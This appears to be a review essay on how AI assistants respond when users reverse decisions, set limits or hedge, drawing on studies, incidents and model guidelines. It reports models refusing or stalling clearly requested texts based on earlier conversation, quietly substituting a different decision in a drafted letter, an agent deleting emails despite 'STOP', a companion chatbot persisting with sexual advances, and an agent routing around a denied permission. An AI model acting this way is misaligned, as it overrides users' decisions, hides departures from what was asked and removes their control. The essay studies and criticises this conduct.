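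New York's current law lacks the special duties toward minors that most of the other states impose, but the state has passed a second law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The restrictions cover simulated emotions and can apply to general-purpose assistants (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). In a memo, the law's sponsor complains of chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

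The limits on manipulative engagement that Tobey and colleagues describe in their overview protect only minors. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, designs that undermine consumers' choices. If they are right, general consumer law might protect adults too, but they don't cite a case that has tested this.

China's draft rules protected users of any age. They required companies to provide convenient ways to exit, let users end a session without obstruction, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use (Mayer Brown, 2026). The final measures took effect on July 15, 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026), but their wording may differ from the draft.

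## What do AI systems do when a user sets a limit or changes direction?

A user who changes her mind partway through a task usually still wants help, just with something different. Suppose a woman spends an hour with an assistant working out why she should resign, and then writes, "I've decided to stay. Write to my manager and say so." Her instruction is explicit and unhesitating, but it goes against almost everything in the conversation so far.

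*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports three studies of such reversals. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant's picture of a user, built from earlier exchanges, overrides her current request without her permission. This is roughly the reverse of sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user has just said.

For the first study, Yang collected 118 public reports from users, mostly forum posts. In one report, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, noted that there had been several "final" attempts, called this procrastination and refused to help. Another assistant refused a technical request and cited the user's earlier, unrelated remark about sleeping badly.

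Earlier messages can also give an assistant good reason to refuse. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The user had set this rule, whereas in the other two cases the assistant had drawn its own conclusions about the user. Yang chose the reports because they described this kind of problem, so they can't show how common it is.

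### Reversing course after ten rounds

In the second study, a program played an executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive discussed the decision with a model for ten rounds. In one version, the executive stayed sure the removal was right. In another, the executive wavered but kept returning to that view. In the third, the executive came to see the removal as a mistake.

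The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. After the first two conversations, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement of an outside search that ruled out Alex's return. Yang ran each version 15 times on each of six models.

| Model | Delivered the requested text | Delivered texts with unrequested changes |
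|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

Yang also gave five of the models (all but Gemini) the same requests as the first message of a new conversation. The models provided the text all 130 times, so those that withheld it before were responding to the earlier conversation, not just to the request.

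The decision itself still affected what two of the models did. Kimi delivered 12 of the 30 job offers but 14 of the 15 announcements, and GLM showed a similar difference. Claude mostly withheld the text in both cases.

Only 24 of the 73 failures to deliver were explicit refusals, and 17 of those came from Kimi. In the other 49, 38 of which came from Claude, the model withheld the text and questioned or put off the decision, often promising to write the text once the executive explained what had changed.

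A model could question an executive's sudden reversal of a major decision, as a human assistant might, and still supply the draft. Yang counted that as delivery, and the executive would still have to send the draft. GPT-5.5 delivered every text and, whenever the executive then invited its opinion, gave one based on the earlier conversation. Across all six models, 268 of 270 replies to that invitation gave such an opinion.

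The executive's earlier wavering seems to have made some models less likely to follow the later instruction. Kimi delivered the job offer in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been firm throughout, but in only 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. Yang concludes that visible doubt made the reversal easier to challenge. A difference of four runs could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's results are stronger evidence. It changed 7 of the 15 letters it wrote after a wavering conversation, sometimes making the decision sound provisional, but changed only one of its other 29 texts.

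This is a poor way to respond to hesitation. The executive's doubts were about keeping Alex out, and the final instruction settled them. An assistant should act on a user's final decision as readily when she has voiced doubts as when she hasn't.

### Changes inside the text

Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 (36%) contained changes the executive hadn't requested. DeepSeek changed 28 of its 29 job offers, nearly always by adding an apology, self-blame or conciliatory wording. An executive might not want to tell Alex in writing that the removal was wrong.

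The 36% figure depends on what counts as a change, since a warm sentence in a job offer could be ordinary drafting. Two language models classified the texts, and Yang settled the 30 cases where their classifications differed.

The changes went further in a second scenario, in which each model spent ten turns helping a founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses cleanly carried out that decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in the other 36 it wrote one that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later.

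GPT-5.4, which Yang used here instead of GPT-5.5, substituted a different decision 13 times and withheld the email twice. Claude withheld it all 15 times, and GLM did best, writing seven faithful emails. The comparison without a conversation covered only the texts about Alex, so the request itself may have caused some of these failures. Models might write cautious emails to boards regardless of what the founder had said before.

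These results apply to the models Yang tested. Some of the same companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may behave differently.

### What people did after each kind of reply

Yang's third study tested how an assistant's response to a reversal affects what people do. The participants, 360 U.S. residents, imagined they had put $10,000 into a startup. They worked with an assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest, and sent it. Later in the scenario, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to pull out too, and told the assistant to write a letter canceling their investment.

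Yang scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned each participant to one. In five of them, the assistant wrote the letter, asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first, or questioned the decision in one of three ways. In the sixth, it presented a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference.

| Assistant's reply | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter | Preferred suspension afterward |
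|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly opposed going ahead at once | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it using the participant's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

Yang measured faithful enactment as the share of participants who sent a cancellation letter, since they had asked the assistant to carry out a decision to cancel. That share was 88.3% when the assistant complied and 11.7% when it substituted a different letter. But almost as many people sent any letter at all in the substitution group as in the compliance group, so a company that tracked only whether users finished the task would see hardly any difference.

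Participants didn't seem to experience the substitution as interference. When asked to rate on a seven-point scale how much the assistant had questioned their decision, they gave an average of 2.57 after the substitution, compared with 2.52 when it complied. The averages were between 4 and 5 in the groups where it asked permission or questioned them openly.

Of the 60 people in the substitution group, 45 sent the suspension letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterward that they wanted to cancel, which contradicted the letter they had sent. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend. They may have noticed the change and agreed with it, or they may have adjusted their view to match the letter. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so the study can't separate these explanations.

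People might read a letter more carefully when the money is real. Participants also couldn't edit the letter, though the assistant would correct it if they pointed out that it should announce their exit. Even so, the experiment shows that a user who makes the final click doesn't necessarily control the decision. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure from the request outside the text and get the user's explicit approval.

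### The cost of asking permission

When the assistant asked permission to give its view, 60.7% of participants sent a letter, about 28 percentage points fewer than when it complied. The question therefore stopped some people from sending a letter, but every letter sent was the one the participant had asked for.

It is less clear whether stopping them was harmful. Some may have reconsidered and been glad they hadn't sent anything. Others may have been put off by having to answer the assistant's question before seeing a draft.

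Results from the compliance group suggest that many participants were unsure about canceling from the start. After the assistant simply did as they asked, 26 of the 60 people in that group (43.3%) said they would rather suspend the investment. Only seven of the 60 hadn't sent a cancellation letter, so at least 19 sent one and then said they preferred to suspend. A person can therefore regret an instruction even when the assistant carried it out exactly as asked.

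The assistant asked 61 people whether they wanted to hear its view. Of the 37 who did, 67.6% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 41.7% of the 24 who went straight ahead. People who already had doubts may have been more likely to want to hear the view, so this gap doesn't show that hearing it changed anyone's mind. A fairer comparison is between the whole permission group, where 57.4% preferred suspension, and the whole compliance group, where 43.3% did. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

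The assistant also asked after participants had given a clear instruction and shown no hesitation. It offered an opinion too, unlike a check-in that only asks whether the person wants to continue. The 28-point drop is therefore a reason for caution about interrupting people who have made a decision, but it may not apply to a short question after "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine."

### Losing track of a change

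An assistant can also fail to follow a new direction because it loses track of what the user now wants. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) spread each of a set of problems with known answers over a conversation of up to seven turns. A simulated user revealed new details, revised old ones (changing New York to Brooklyn, for example) and switched between related tasks. By the last turn, the user was always asking the original question, so the researchers could check the answer.

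GPT-5.5 answered 99.0% of math problems correctly when it received the whole question at once and 80.5% after six of these changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 82.0%, and Kimi K2.6's from 96.5% to 79.5%. GPT-5.5 had delivered every text in Yang's test with the executive, so a model that readily accepts a change of direction can still make mistakes when following it. Some of the changes only added information, though, and were not changes of mind.

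Changes can be harder to handle when an agent has already started acting. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents about 60% of the way through tasks on websites, with messages that added, corrected or dropped a requirement. After an added requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Without the message, Opus would have met the final request only 13% of the time, so it used the new information. Some of the remaining failures may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption. The study did not test what agents do when a user tells them to stop.

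In an account that Willison (2026) reproduces, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to save space, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

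OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails and continued after being told "STOP", until Yue, the user, physically intervened. This is one user's experience, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore such commands, but it does show that a limit can disappear during a long task without the user lifting it. An agent that continues after "STOP" can't be relied on to pause after a hesitation such as "hmm, wait".

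Users have few ways to limit an agent once it is running. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a review of incidents involving agents, finds that controls tend to offer only full operation or shutting a feature down. In the incidents it describes, people couldn't halt the agents through the interface they had used to direct them. A user with doubts about one batch of emails needs a more limited control, such as a way to pause before the next batch.

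### Personal limits with companion chatbots

Some users of the companion app Replika have also reported that its sexual advances continued after they tried to stop them. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) identified 800 complaints about unwanted sexual behavior by the chatbot among 35,105 negative reviews posted between 2017 and 2023. In 177 of these complaints (22.1%), users described the behavior persisting, sometimes after they had written "no" or "stop". In 85 (10.6%), they described safety features that hadn't worked. Some had rated the chatbot's messages down, told it to stop or chosen a nonromantic relationship such as "brother", but the advances had continued.

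Those percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often Replika ignored a refusal. Complaints of this kind made up at most about 3% of the app's reviews in any month, but many users never write a review. The complaints fell sharply after the company restricted the app's sexual features in 2023. That shows the company could prevent many of the advances, but it doesn't show that the chatbot had become better at responding to "no".

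Newer accounts describe similar behavior. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she ordered her AI companion to stop making sexual remarks, it apologized and then started again. Another objected to her companion turning every topic toward sex, and it replied that this was part of its nature. An apology is easy to mistake for acceptance of the limit, so a test would have to follow the conversation for several more turns. A system may have reasons to persist with some things a user has declined, such as a crisis referral, but those reasons don't apply to sexual advances.

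*CompanionSafe* reports rates of unsafe conversations, though these cover a much wider range of behavior. Ten models played companions while another model played a user and tried to draw out a particular kind of harm. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. At seven turns, the rate ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

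The test covered 13 kinds of harm, including hate speech and false information, so these rates don't measure how often models ignore a user's limits. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Still, only 16% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe in the model's first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed most of them.

### Negotiating control with a companion

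The 22 adults who talked with the companion chatbot Day for about a month had milder disagreements with it. Depending on the date, Yun and colleagues instructed Day either to explore topics in depth and keep going even if the user deflected, or to follow the user's cues and move between topics. Most participants experienced both approaches.

Half of them said in interviews that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One woman tried to steer the conversation away from law school, but Day kept returning to it. She also explicitly asked it to change one word, saying "partner" instead of "boyfriend". Day kept using "boyfriend" and told her that "partner" felt too formal.

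Day often responded to short or evasive answers by asking for more. When one participant gave curt replies, Day wrote, "Give me some more, please." It left a topic more often when users set a clear limit, though the exchange about "boyfriend" was an exception. This disadvantages users who prefer to hint.

Not everyone minded Day taking the lead. One woman said that when she complained to ChatGPT, it agreed with her and she kept spiraling, whereas Day changed the subject and interrupted her train of thought. She hadn't asked it to, but she was glad it did.

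After the month of chats, the researchers showed participants Day's instructions. One participant had believed that Day had learned not to dig deeper, but that version of Day never dug deeper with anyone. A chatbot that changes the subject every few messages will sometimes do so when a user wants it to, and the user may reasonably think it was responding to their reluctance. To find out whether a system recognizes reluctance, researchers need to compare how it behaves with reluctant users and with users who are happy to continue.

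After seeing the instructions, 12 of the 22 wanted to set their own limits, such as telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". With a setting like that, a tired user could state her limit once instead of relying on short answers to convey it.

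## How should a model respond to a soft sign of reluctance?

When a user says "stop", an assistant should stop. When a user hedges or gives a short answer, the assistant has more options. From least to most disruptive, it can continue, slow down or offer less, mention an easy way to decline, ask one neutral question, pause an action, or stop. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to be reluctant and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

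### From continuing to stopping

The same response can leave the user free or put pressure on her, depending on its wording.

| Response | What the user said | Better wording | Worse wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | "hm, ok", about a new font | "Done. The headings are in Garamond now." | "You seem hesitant. Are you really comfortable with this font?" |
| Slow down or offer less | "ok. I'll have a think", after advice on savings | "Sounds good." | "While you think, here are three more reasons." |
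| Mention an easy way out | "he says nothing", in an interrogation scene | "The guard looks at the door. (We can end the scene here if you like.)" | "(You can quit, but you'd miss the twist.)" |
| Check in | "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine", about sending an email | "Send it now, or leave it in your drafts?" | "Great, so you're ready to send it?" |
| Pause the action | "hmm, wait", while an agent deletes photos | "I've paused after 40 photos. I won't delete any more unless you tell me to." | "I've paused. I'll delete the rest in a minute unless you object." |
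| Stop | "can you leave it in my drafts for now?" | "It's in your drafts." | "It's in your drafts, though it's a shame after all that work." |

When a user shows a soft sign of reluctance, such as a two-word reply about a new font, the model is often right to continue. If she turns out to dislike the font, she can change it back in seconds. Making a claim about her feelings based on two words would be worse, because she would then have to explain her reaction to a minor change.

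Slowing down suits conversation, where there is usually no single action to hold back. The woman who answered a question about her father's diagnosis with "it's ok I guess" and then asked for soup recipes needs only the recipes. The assistant doesn't have to mention that it noticed her reluctance. Misreading her does little harm, because she can bring her father up again.

The assistant can offer an easy way out in one sentence that doesn't require an answer. This is useful in role-play, where the player may feel awkward about breaking character. Putting the offer in parentheses shows that the assistant has stepped outside the story. Repeating the offer every turn would spoil the scene.

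Check-ins need the most careful wording, because a question can make one answer easier to give than the other. "Great, so you're ready to send it?" favors a yes. "You've put so much work into this. Shall I send it?" favors a yes more strongly, because holding back would seem to waste the work. A question can also favor a no, as in "You don't really want to resign today, do you?"

Even a neutral question can get an unclear reply. If she answers "okay" when asked whether to send the email or wait, the assistant still doesn't know which she wants. Asking a third time would start to look like pressure, so the assistant can leave the email in her drafts, tell her so, and let her send it whenever she likes.

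When an assistant pauses an action and the user doesn't reply, it should leave everything as it is. If it instead goes ahead with deleting photos after one minute, a user who has gone to answer the door loses them.

### When doctors didn't accept a no

*What happens when patients say "no" to offers of referral*, by Albury, Webb and colleagues, analyzes 226 recordings of British general practitioners (GPs) talking to patients with obesity during a clinical trial. At the end of an ordinary appointment, the GP offered a referral to a free 12-week weight-loss program, aiming to spend about 30 seconds on it.

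In 26 consultations, the patient's first response was an explicit refusal, such as "No" or "No, not interested". In 12 of these, the GP gave more information about the benefits of losing weight, and in 11 the GP accepted the refusal and moved to end the appointment. A single clinician handled the other three differently, taking more time than a GP normally has.

No patient who had refused went on to accept after a GP tried to persuade them. They usually objected at greater length, and some became frustrated or angry. After one man said "Not really" and then "No", his GP asked whether he had thought about losing weight. He explained that after several operations his knees were too bad for serious exercise. The GP then cited evidence that the program worked for people who find exercise difficult, and the man said the subject made him angry. The GP told him the choice was his but almost immediately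 encouraged him to accept, and telling people they are free to choose doesn't help much when more persuasion follows.

In another consultation, a man refused, and the GP asked him to come back in a month so that she could weigh him. He replied "That's fine" several times, in a clipped voice. When she said she was switching off the recorder, he answered, "Good." A model reading the transcript would see repeated agreement. Short agreements that follow a refusal are therefore weak evidence that someone has changed their mind.

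Consultations were shorter and friendlier when GPs accepted the refusal. One GP said "that's fair enough" and suggested checking the patient's weight again in a month, and the patient agreed without any sign of annoyance. Another, after a patient said no, asked, "Even if I said it was free?" and dropped the subject when the patient said no again. Checking once for a misunderstanding, or suggesting a return to the subject later, didn't cause trouble when the GP treated the refusal as legitimate.

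Twelve attempts at persuasion are too few to show that persuasion never works. If it succeeded one time in five, 12 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The GPs were not randomly assigned to persuade or accept, so some may have pressed patients who were already irritable. Albury and colleagues also suggest that taking part in a trial may have made the GPs push harder than usual.

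The study covers only explicit refusals, so it can't show how people react when someone presses them after a hedge. The stakes were also low, since patients who turned down the program could still lose weight another way. But in a study of vaccine-hesitant parents that Albury and colleagues cite, about half of those who resisted at first agreed when the clinician persisted. Protecting a child from disease may also justify more persistence than enrolling a patient in a weight-loss program.

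### What counselors do when a client argues against change

Motivational interviewing, the counseling approach behind the smoking chatbot MIBot, deals with people who are still undecided, such as a smoker who wants both to quit and to keep smoking. When she argues against quitting, the counselor is not supposed to argue back. She already knows both sides, so if the counselor argues for quitting, she will tend to argue for smoking and may persuade herself to continue.

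Suppose a smoker tells her counselor, "I should quit, but a cigarette is the only break I get." The counselor might reflect this back by saying, "Smoking gives you a break, and you also think it's time to stop." The counselor can also acknowledge that the decision is hers, or ask whether she would like information before giving it.

A small experiment partly supports the advice against arguing. In *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counseling style, a client-centered style or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced more resistance. The more a counselor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, but counselors may have confronted the clients who were least willing to change. The two styles didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking.

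Motivational interviewing as a whole has modest effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies. On average, clients did 0.28 standard deviations better than those in weak comparison groups, such as waiting lists. Against other specific treatments, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant. These figures don't isolate the effect of declining to argue.

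An assistant can borrow some of this. When the man asking about index funds says he'll have a think, it can accept that and leave the decision with him. But a counselor helping someone quit smoking wants the client to quit, and chooses which remarks to reflect back partly to bring out the client's own reasons for quitting. An assistant talking to the woman with the resignation email has no comparable reason to favor resigning or staying, and it would be steering her if it used the same technique.

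A reflection can also go further than the evidence supports. A counselor who has listened to a smoker for ten minutes has plenty to base one on, but "I guess" is little basis for telling a user "Part of you isn't ready to leave your job."

### A rule for when to ask

An assistant can decide whether to ask by comparing the expected harm to the user from continuing, stopping, and asking. Let p be the probability that the user is reluctant, H the harm of continuing against her will, L the loss from stopping when she wanted to go on, and c the burden of being asked. H, L, and c are measured on the same scale.

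If the assistant continues, it does harm only if she is reluctant, so the expected loss is pH. If it stops, she loses something only if she was willing, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Suppose for now that her answer always reveals what she wants and that the assistant then does it. The loss from asking is then c, whether or not she is reluctant.

Asking is therefore better than continuing when pH is greater than c, and better than stopping when (1 − p)L is greater than c.

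In an invented example, p = 0.3, L = 10 and c = 2. The 30% chance of reluctance is about the same as the chance after a flag from the detector in the earlier base-rate example. The user has said "I guess" both to a small wording edit, where H is 1, and to sending the resignation email, where H is 100.

| Step | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of asking | Expected cost of stopping | Best choice |
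|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the wording | 0.3 | 2 | 7 | Continue |
| Send the resignation email | 30 | 2 | 7 | Ask |

The same words call for different responses because the harm differs. The assistant should make the edit without comment and ask before it sends the email.

The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because with these values asking about the email is best whenever p is between 2% and 80%. Above 80%, the user is so likely to be reluctant that the assistant should leave the email unsent without asking. It should never ask about the edit, because even if she were definitely reluctant, continuing would mean a loss of 1 and asking a loss of 2.

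The values must reflect the user's interests. If a company counted its own lost screen time as part of L, stopping would look worse, and the formula could then justify keeping someone in a conversation she wanted to leave.

Oddly, the rule can also require the assistant to ask again after a plain yes. In the example of 100 invented users, 86 gave a plain yes to sending the email, but five of them didn't want it sent. That is nearly 6%, well above the 2% threshold, so the assistant would have to ask all 86 again. But those five already said yes to a direct question and might well do so again.

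### Is asking really cheap and neutral?

That example shows that asking doesn't always reveal reluctance. If a share m of reluctant users say yes anyway, the expected loss from asking is c + pmH, which for the resignation email is 2 + 30m. If half of them say yes, the expected loss is 17, compared with 30 for sending the email straight away and 7 for leaving it in her drafts. Leaving it in her drafts is the best of the three options once more than one in six reluctant users would say yes.

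Neutral wording therefore matters. If "Great, so you're ready to send it?" makes reluctant users more likely to say yes, asking can be worse than leaving the email unsent and telling the user where it is, since a user who wanted it sent can say so.

People may also approve things they don't understand. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts and argue that a person nominally "in the loop" can't provide adequate oversight without the power to intervene, the authority to act, and access to the information needed to understand the situation. They warn that an agent's confident account of its work can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A useful check-in about the email would name the recipient and the time: "Send this to Dana now, or leave it in your drafts?"

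Questions can put willing people off too. When Yang's assistant asked permission to give its view, the share of people who sent a letter was 28 percentage points lower than when it complied without asking. If a check-in led 28% of willing users to drop the email, the expected loss from asking would rise by about 2, to 4, using the values above. Asking would still be the best choice here, as long as reluctant users answered honestly. The added loss matters more for minor steps, where there is less harm to prevent.

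A user who gets too many questions may stop reading them. A developer could have the model ask only before steps the user can't reverse, and let the user undo the rest.

If an agent has a doubt late at night and its user is asleep until eight, waiting for her answer could lose a night's work. The agent can usually do the other tasks and leave the doubtful step for the morning. That works for a resignation email with no deadline. If her contract requires notice by midnight, the loss from waiting (L) is far larger, and the agent has a good reason to try to reach her.

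### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in January, and OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more emphasis on character.

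Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. Claude may voice a concern about an instruction and still follow it. Human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

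In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also discusses a case close to the resignation email, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can point this out and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made."

This principle would stop an assistant from quietly discarding the email because it predicts that the person would regret sending it. It also seems to count against sending the email on a half-answer like "I guess" on the assumption that most people who say this turn out to be willing, since that is also a prediction. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec tells GPT to check when it expects someone might not endorse her own request on reflection.

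Anthropic forbids Claude from using techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly fails this test. "You've put so much work into this" is harder to judge, because it may be true and relevant but still make waiting feel like a waste. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section to its Model Spec in October 2025 that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

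Anthropic and OpenAI both reject engagement as a goal in itself. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them.

Models don't always meet these standards. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the "one more thing" that kept people talking to the chatbot Jessie. Claude Opus 4.6 also used engagement hooks in tests by Huang and colleagues. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

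Anthropic's guidance on confirming actions is close to the decision rule. Anthropic recognizes that waiting for a person can add a lot of time to a long task, and wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices easy to reverse. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action, which is when H is large.

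In September 2025, OpenAI added principles under which agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible approaches, and minimize and disclose irreversible actions. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 revision lets users override the principle on side effects, so a user who is tired of warnings about them may be able to turn them off.

A product can also require confirmation whether or not the user hesitates. ChatGPT Wallet, described in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, lets an agent shop for the user. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with their face or fingerprint. This catches some reluctant users who would never have expressed their hesitation in the chat. But a doubtful approval looks the same as a confident one, and a confirmation at checkout doesn't help someone who wants to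 leave a conversation.

These principles give a model good reasons to ask before an irreversible step, but they don't settle whether "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" is enough to authorize an email, how likely reluctance must be before the model asks, or how many times it may ask. They also don't settle how a short answer about a painful subject should change the model's response when there is no action to confirm. If the user answers the check-in with "yeah, I don't know, whatever you think", the model has to work out for itself that the email should stay in her drafts.

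## When does attention to reluctance become paternalism?

An assistant that looks for signs of reluctance can come to trust its own reading of a user over what she tells it. Suppose the woman with the resignation email reads the final draft and writes, "Yes, send it now." The assistant remembers her earlier hedging, predicts that she will regret resigning, and leaves the email in her drafts. This is paternalism because the assistant has interfered with her choice, without her agreement, for what it takes to be her own good.

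Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for calling an act paternalistic. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented to it, and it is done only because the actor believes it will be good for them. All three hold here, but either of two small changes to the story would remove one. If she had asked the assistant last week to hold any email she writes after midnight, she would have consented to the delay. If she had answered "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine", the assistant could hold the email because it lacked clear permission, without any opinion about whether she should resign.

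### Soft and hard paternalism

Dworkin explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man who speaks only Japanese is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows.

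With the resignation email, a soft check might be, "Your contract requires a month's notice, and this gives two weeks. Send it anyway?" If she says yes and the assistant still refuses for her own good, that would be hard paternalism.

Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, a choice deserves protection when it is "voluntary enough", and that this standard rises with the seriousness and irreversibility of the possible harm. Pressure from others, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg was writing mainly about criminal law, but the idea applies fairly well to an AI assistant. Like the decision rule in the previous section, it supports more checking before a resignation than before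 a font change.

Expected regret doesn't make a choice less voluntary. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking even though they know older smokers often wish they hadn't started. On Feinberg's view, stopping them for the sake of their older selves would still be hard paternalism. OpenAI's guidance on angry emails, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion.

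A standard like "voluntary enough" is easy to abuse. Most people are tired, upset or in a hurry at some point in the day, so a model could usually cite one of these states to justify interfering. Arneson also points out that a person's settled values may include a disposition to decide on impulse. A user who never rereads her emails may therefore be acting in line with her values.

Arneson thinks Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism is too strict. He regards an absolute ban as fanaticism when the good at stake is enormous and the interference is very slight. That argument has some force when a life is at risk, but it does little to justify blocking someone's resignation, which is a large interference in a decision about her own career.

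### Two ways a model can go wrong

A model can read reluctance into a clear instruction. For example, a user writes "Send it now", and the assistant replies, "Part of you still seems unsure." Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging someone by a standard within her own point of view, such as her "true" self, from judging her by an outside one. An assistant that appeals to the user's true self can sound respectful because it seems to be helping her do what she really wants. But she has no good way to answer it, because the assistant can treat a denial as more evidence of doubt.

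*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from their behavior, warns of this risk. AI systems often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgments behind their output. The paper suggests letting users edit the system's proposals. The same risk appeared in Yang's tests, where some models treated an executive's earlier doubts as a reason to question or soften a later decision.

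A model can also recognize a refusal and override it on the assumption that its judgment is better than the user's. An agent can do this without arguing with the user at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents look for another route after someone denies them permission. Suppose a user won't let an agent open her contacts, so it finds her manager's address on the company website. That solves the problem if she was only protecting her contacts, but it goes around her refusal if she didn't want to email her manager at all. The agent should ask which she meant before it tries the website.

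### Hard cases

Some people say "I guess" about almost everything. If a user has hedged in 40 of her last 50 approvals and never reversed one, another "I guess" gives the assistant almost no information about what she wants, and it should usually go ahead. It should be more careful if she has often undone things she approved this way, if the next step is irreversible, or if she departs from her habit. For example, if someone always types "I guess, sure", a bare "I guess" may be worth asking about.

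Someone using a second language may hesitate because she is looking for a word. In *Cross linguistic perspectives on pausing*, Chinese speakers of English paused nearly twice as often as native speakers when they spoke without preparation. Listeners seem to allow for this. The University of Vienna's *New study*, which summarizes experiments on pauses in conversation, reports that a long pause made native speakers seem less helpful but had little effect on how people judged non-native speakers.

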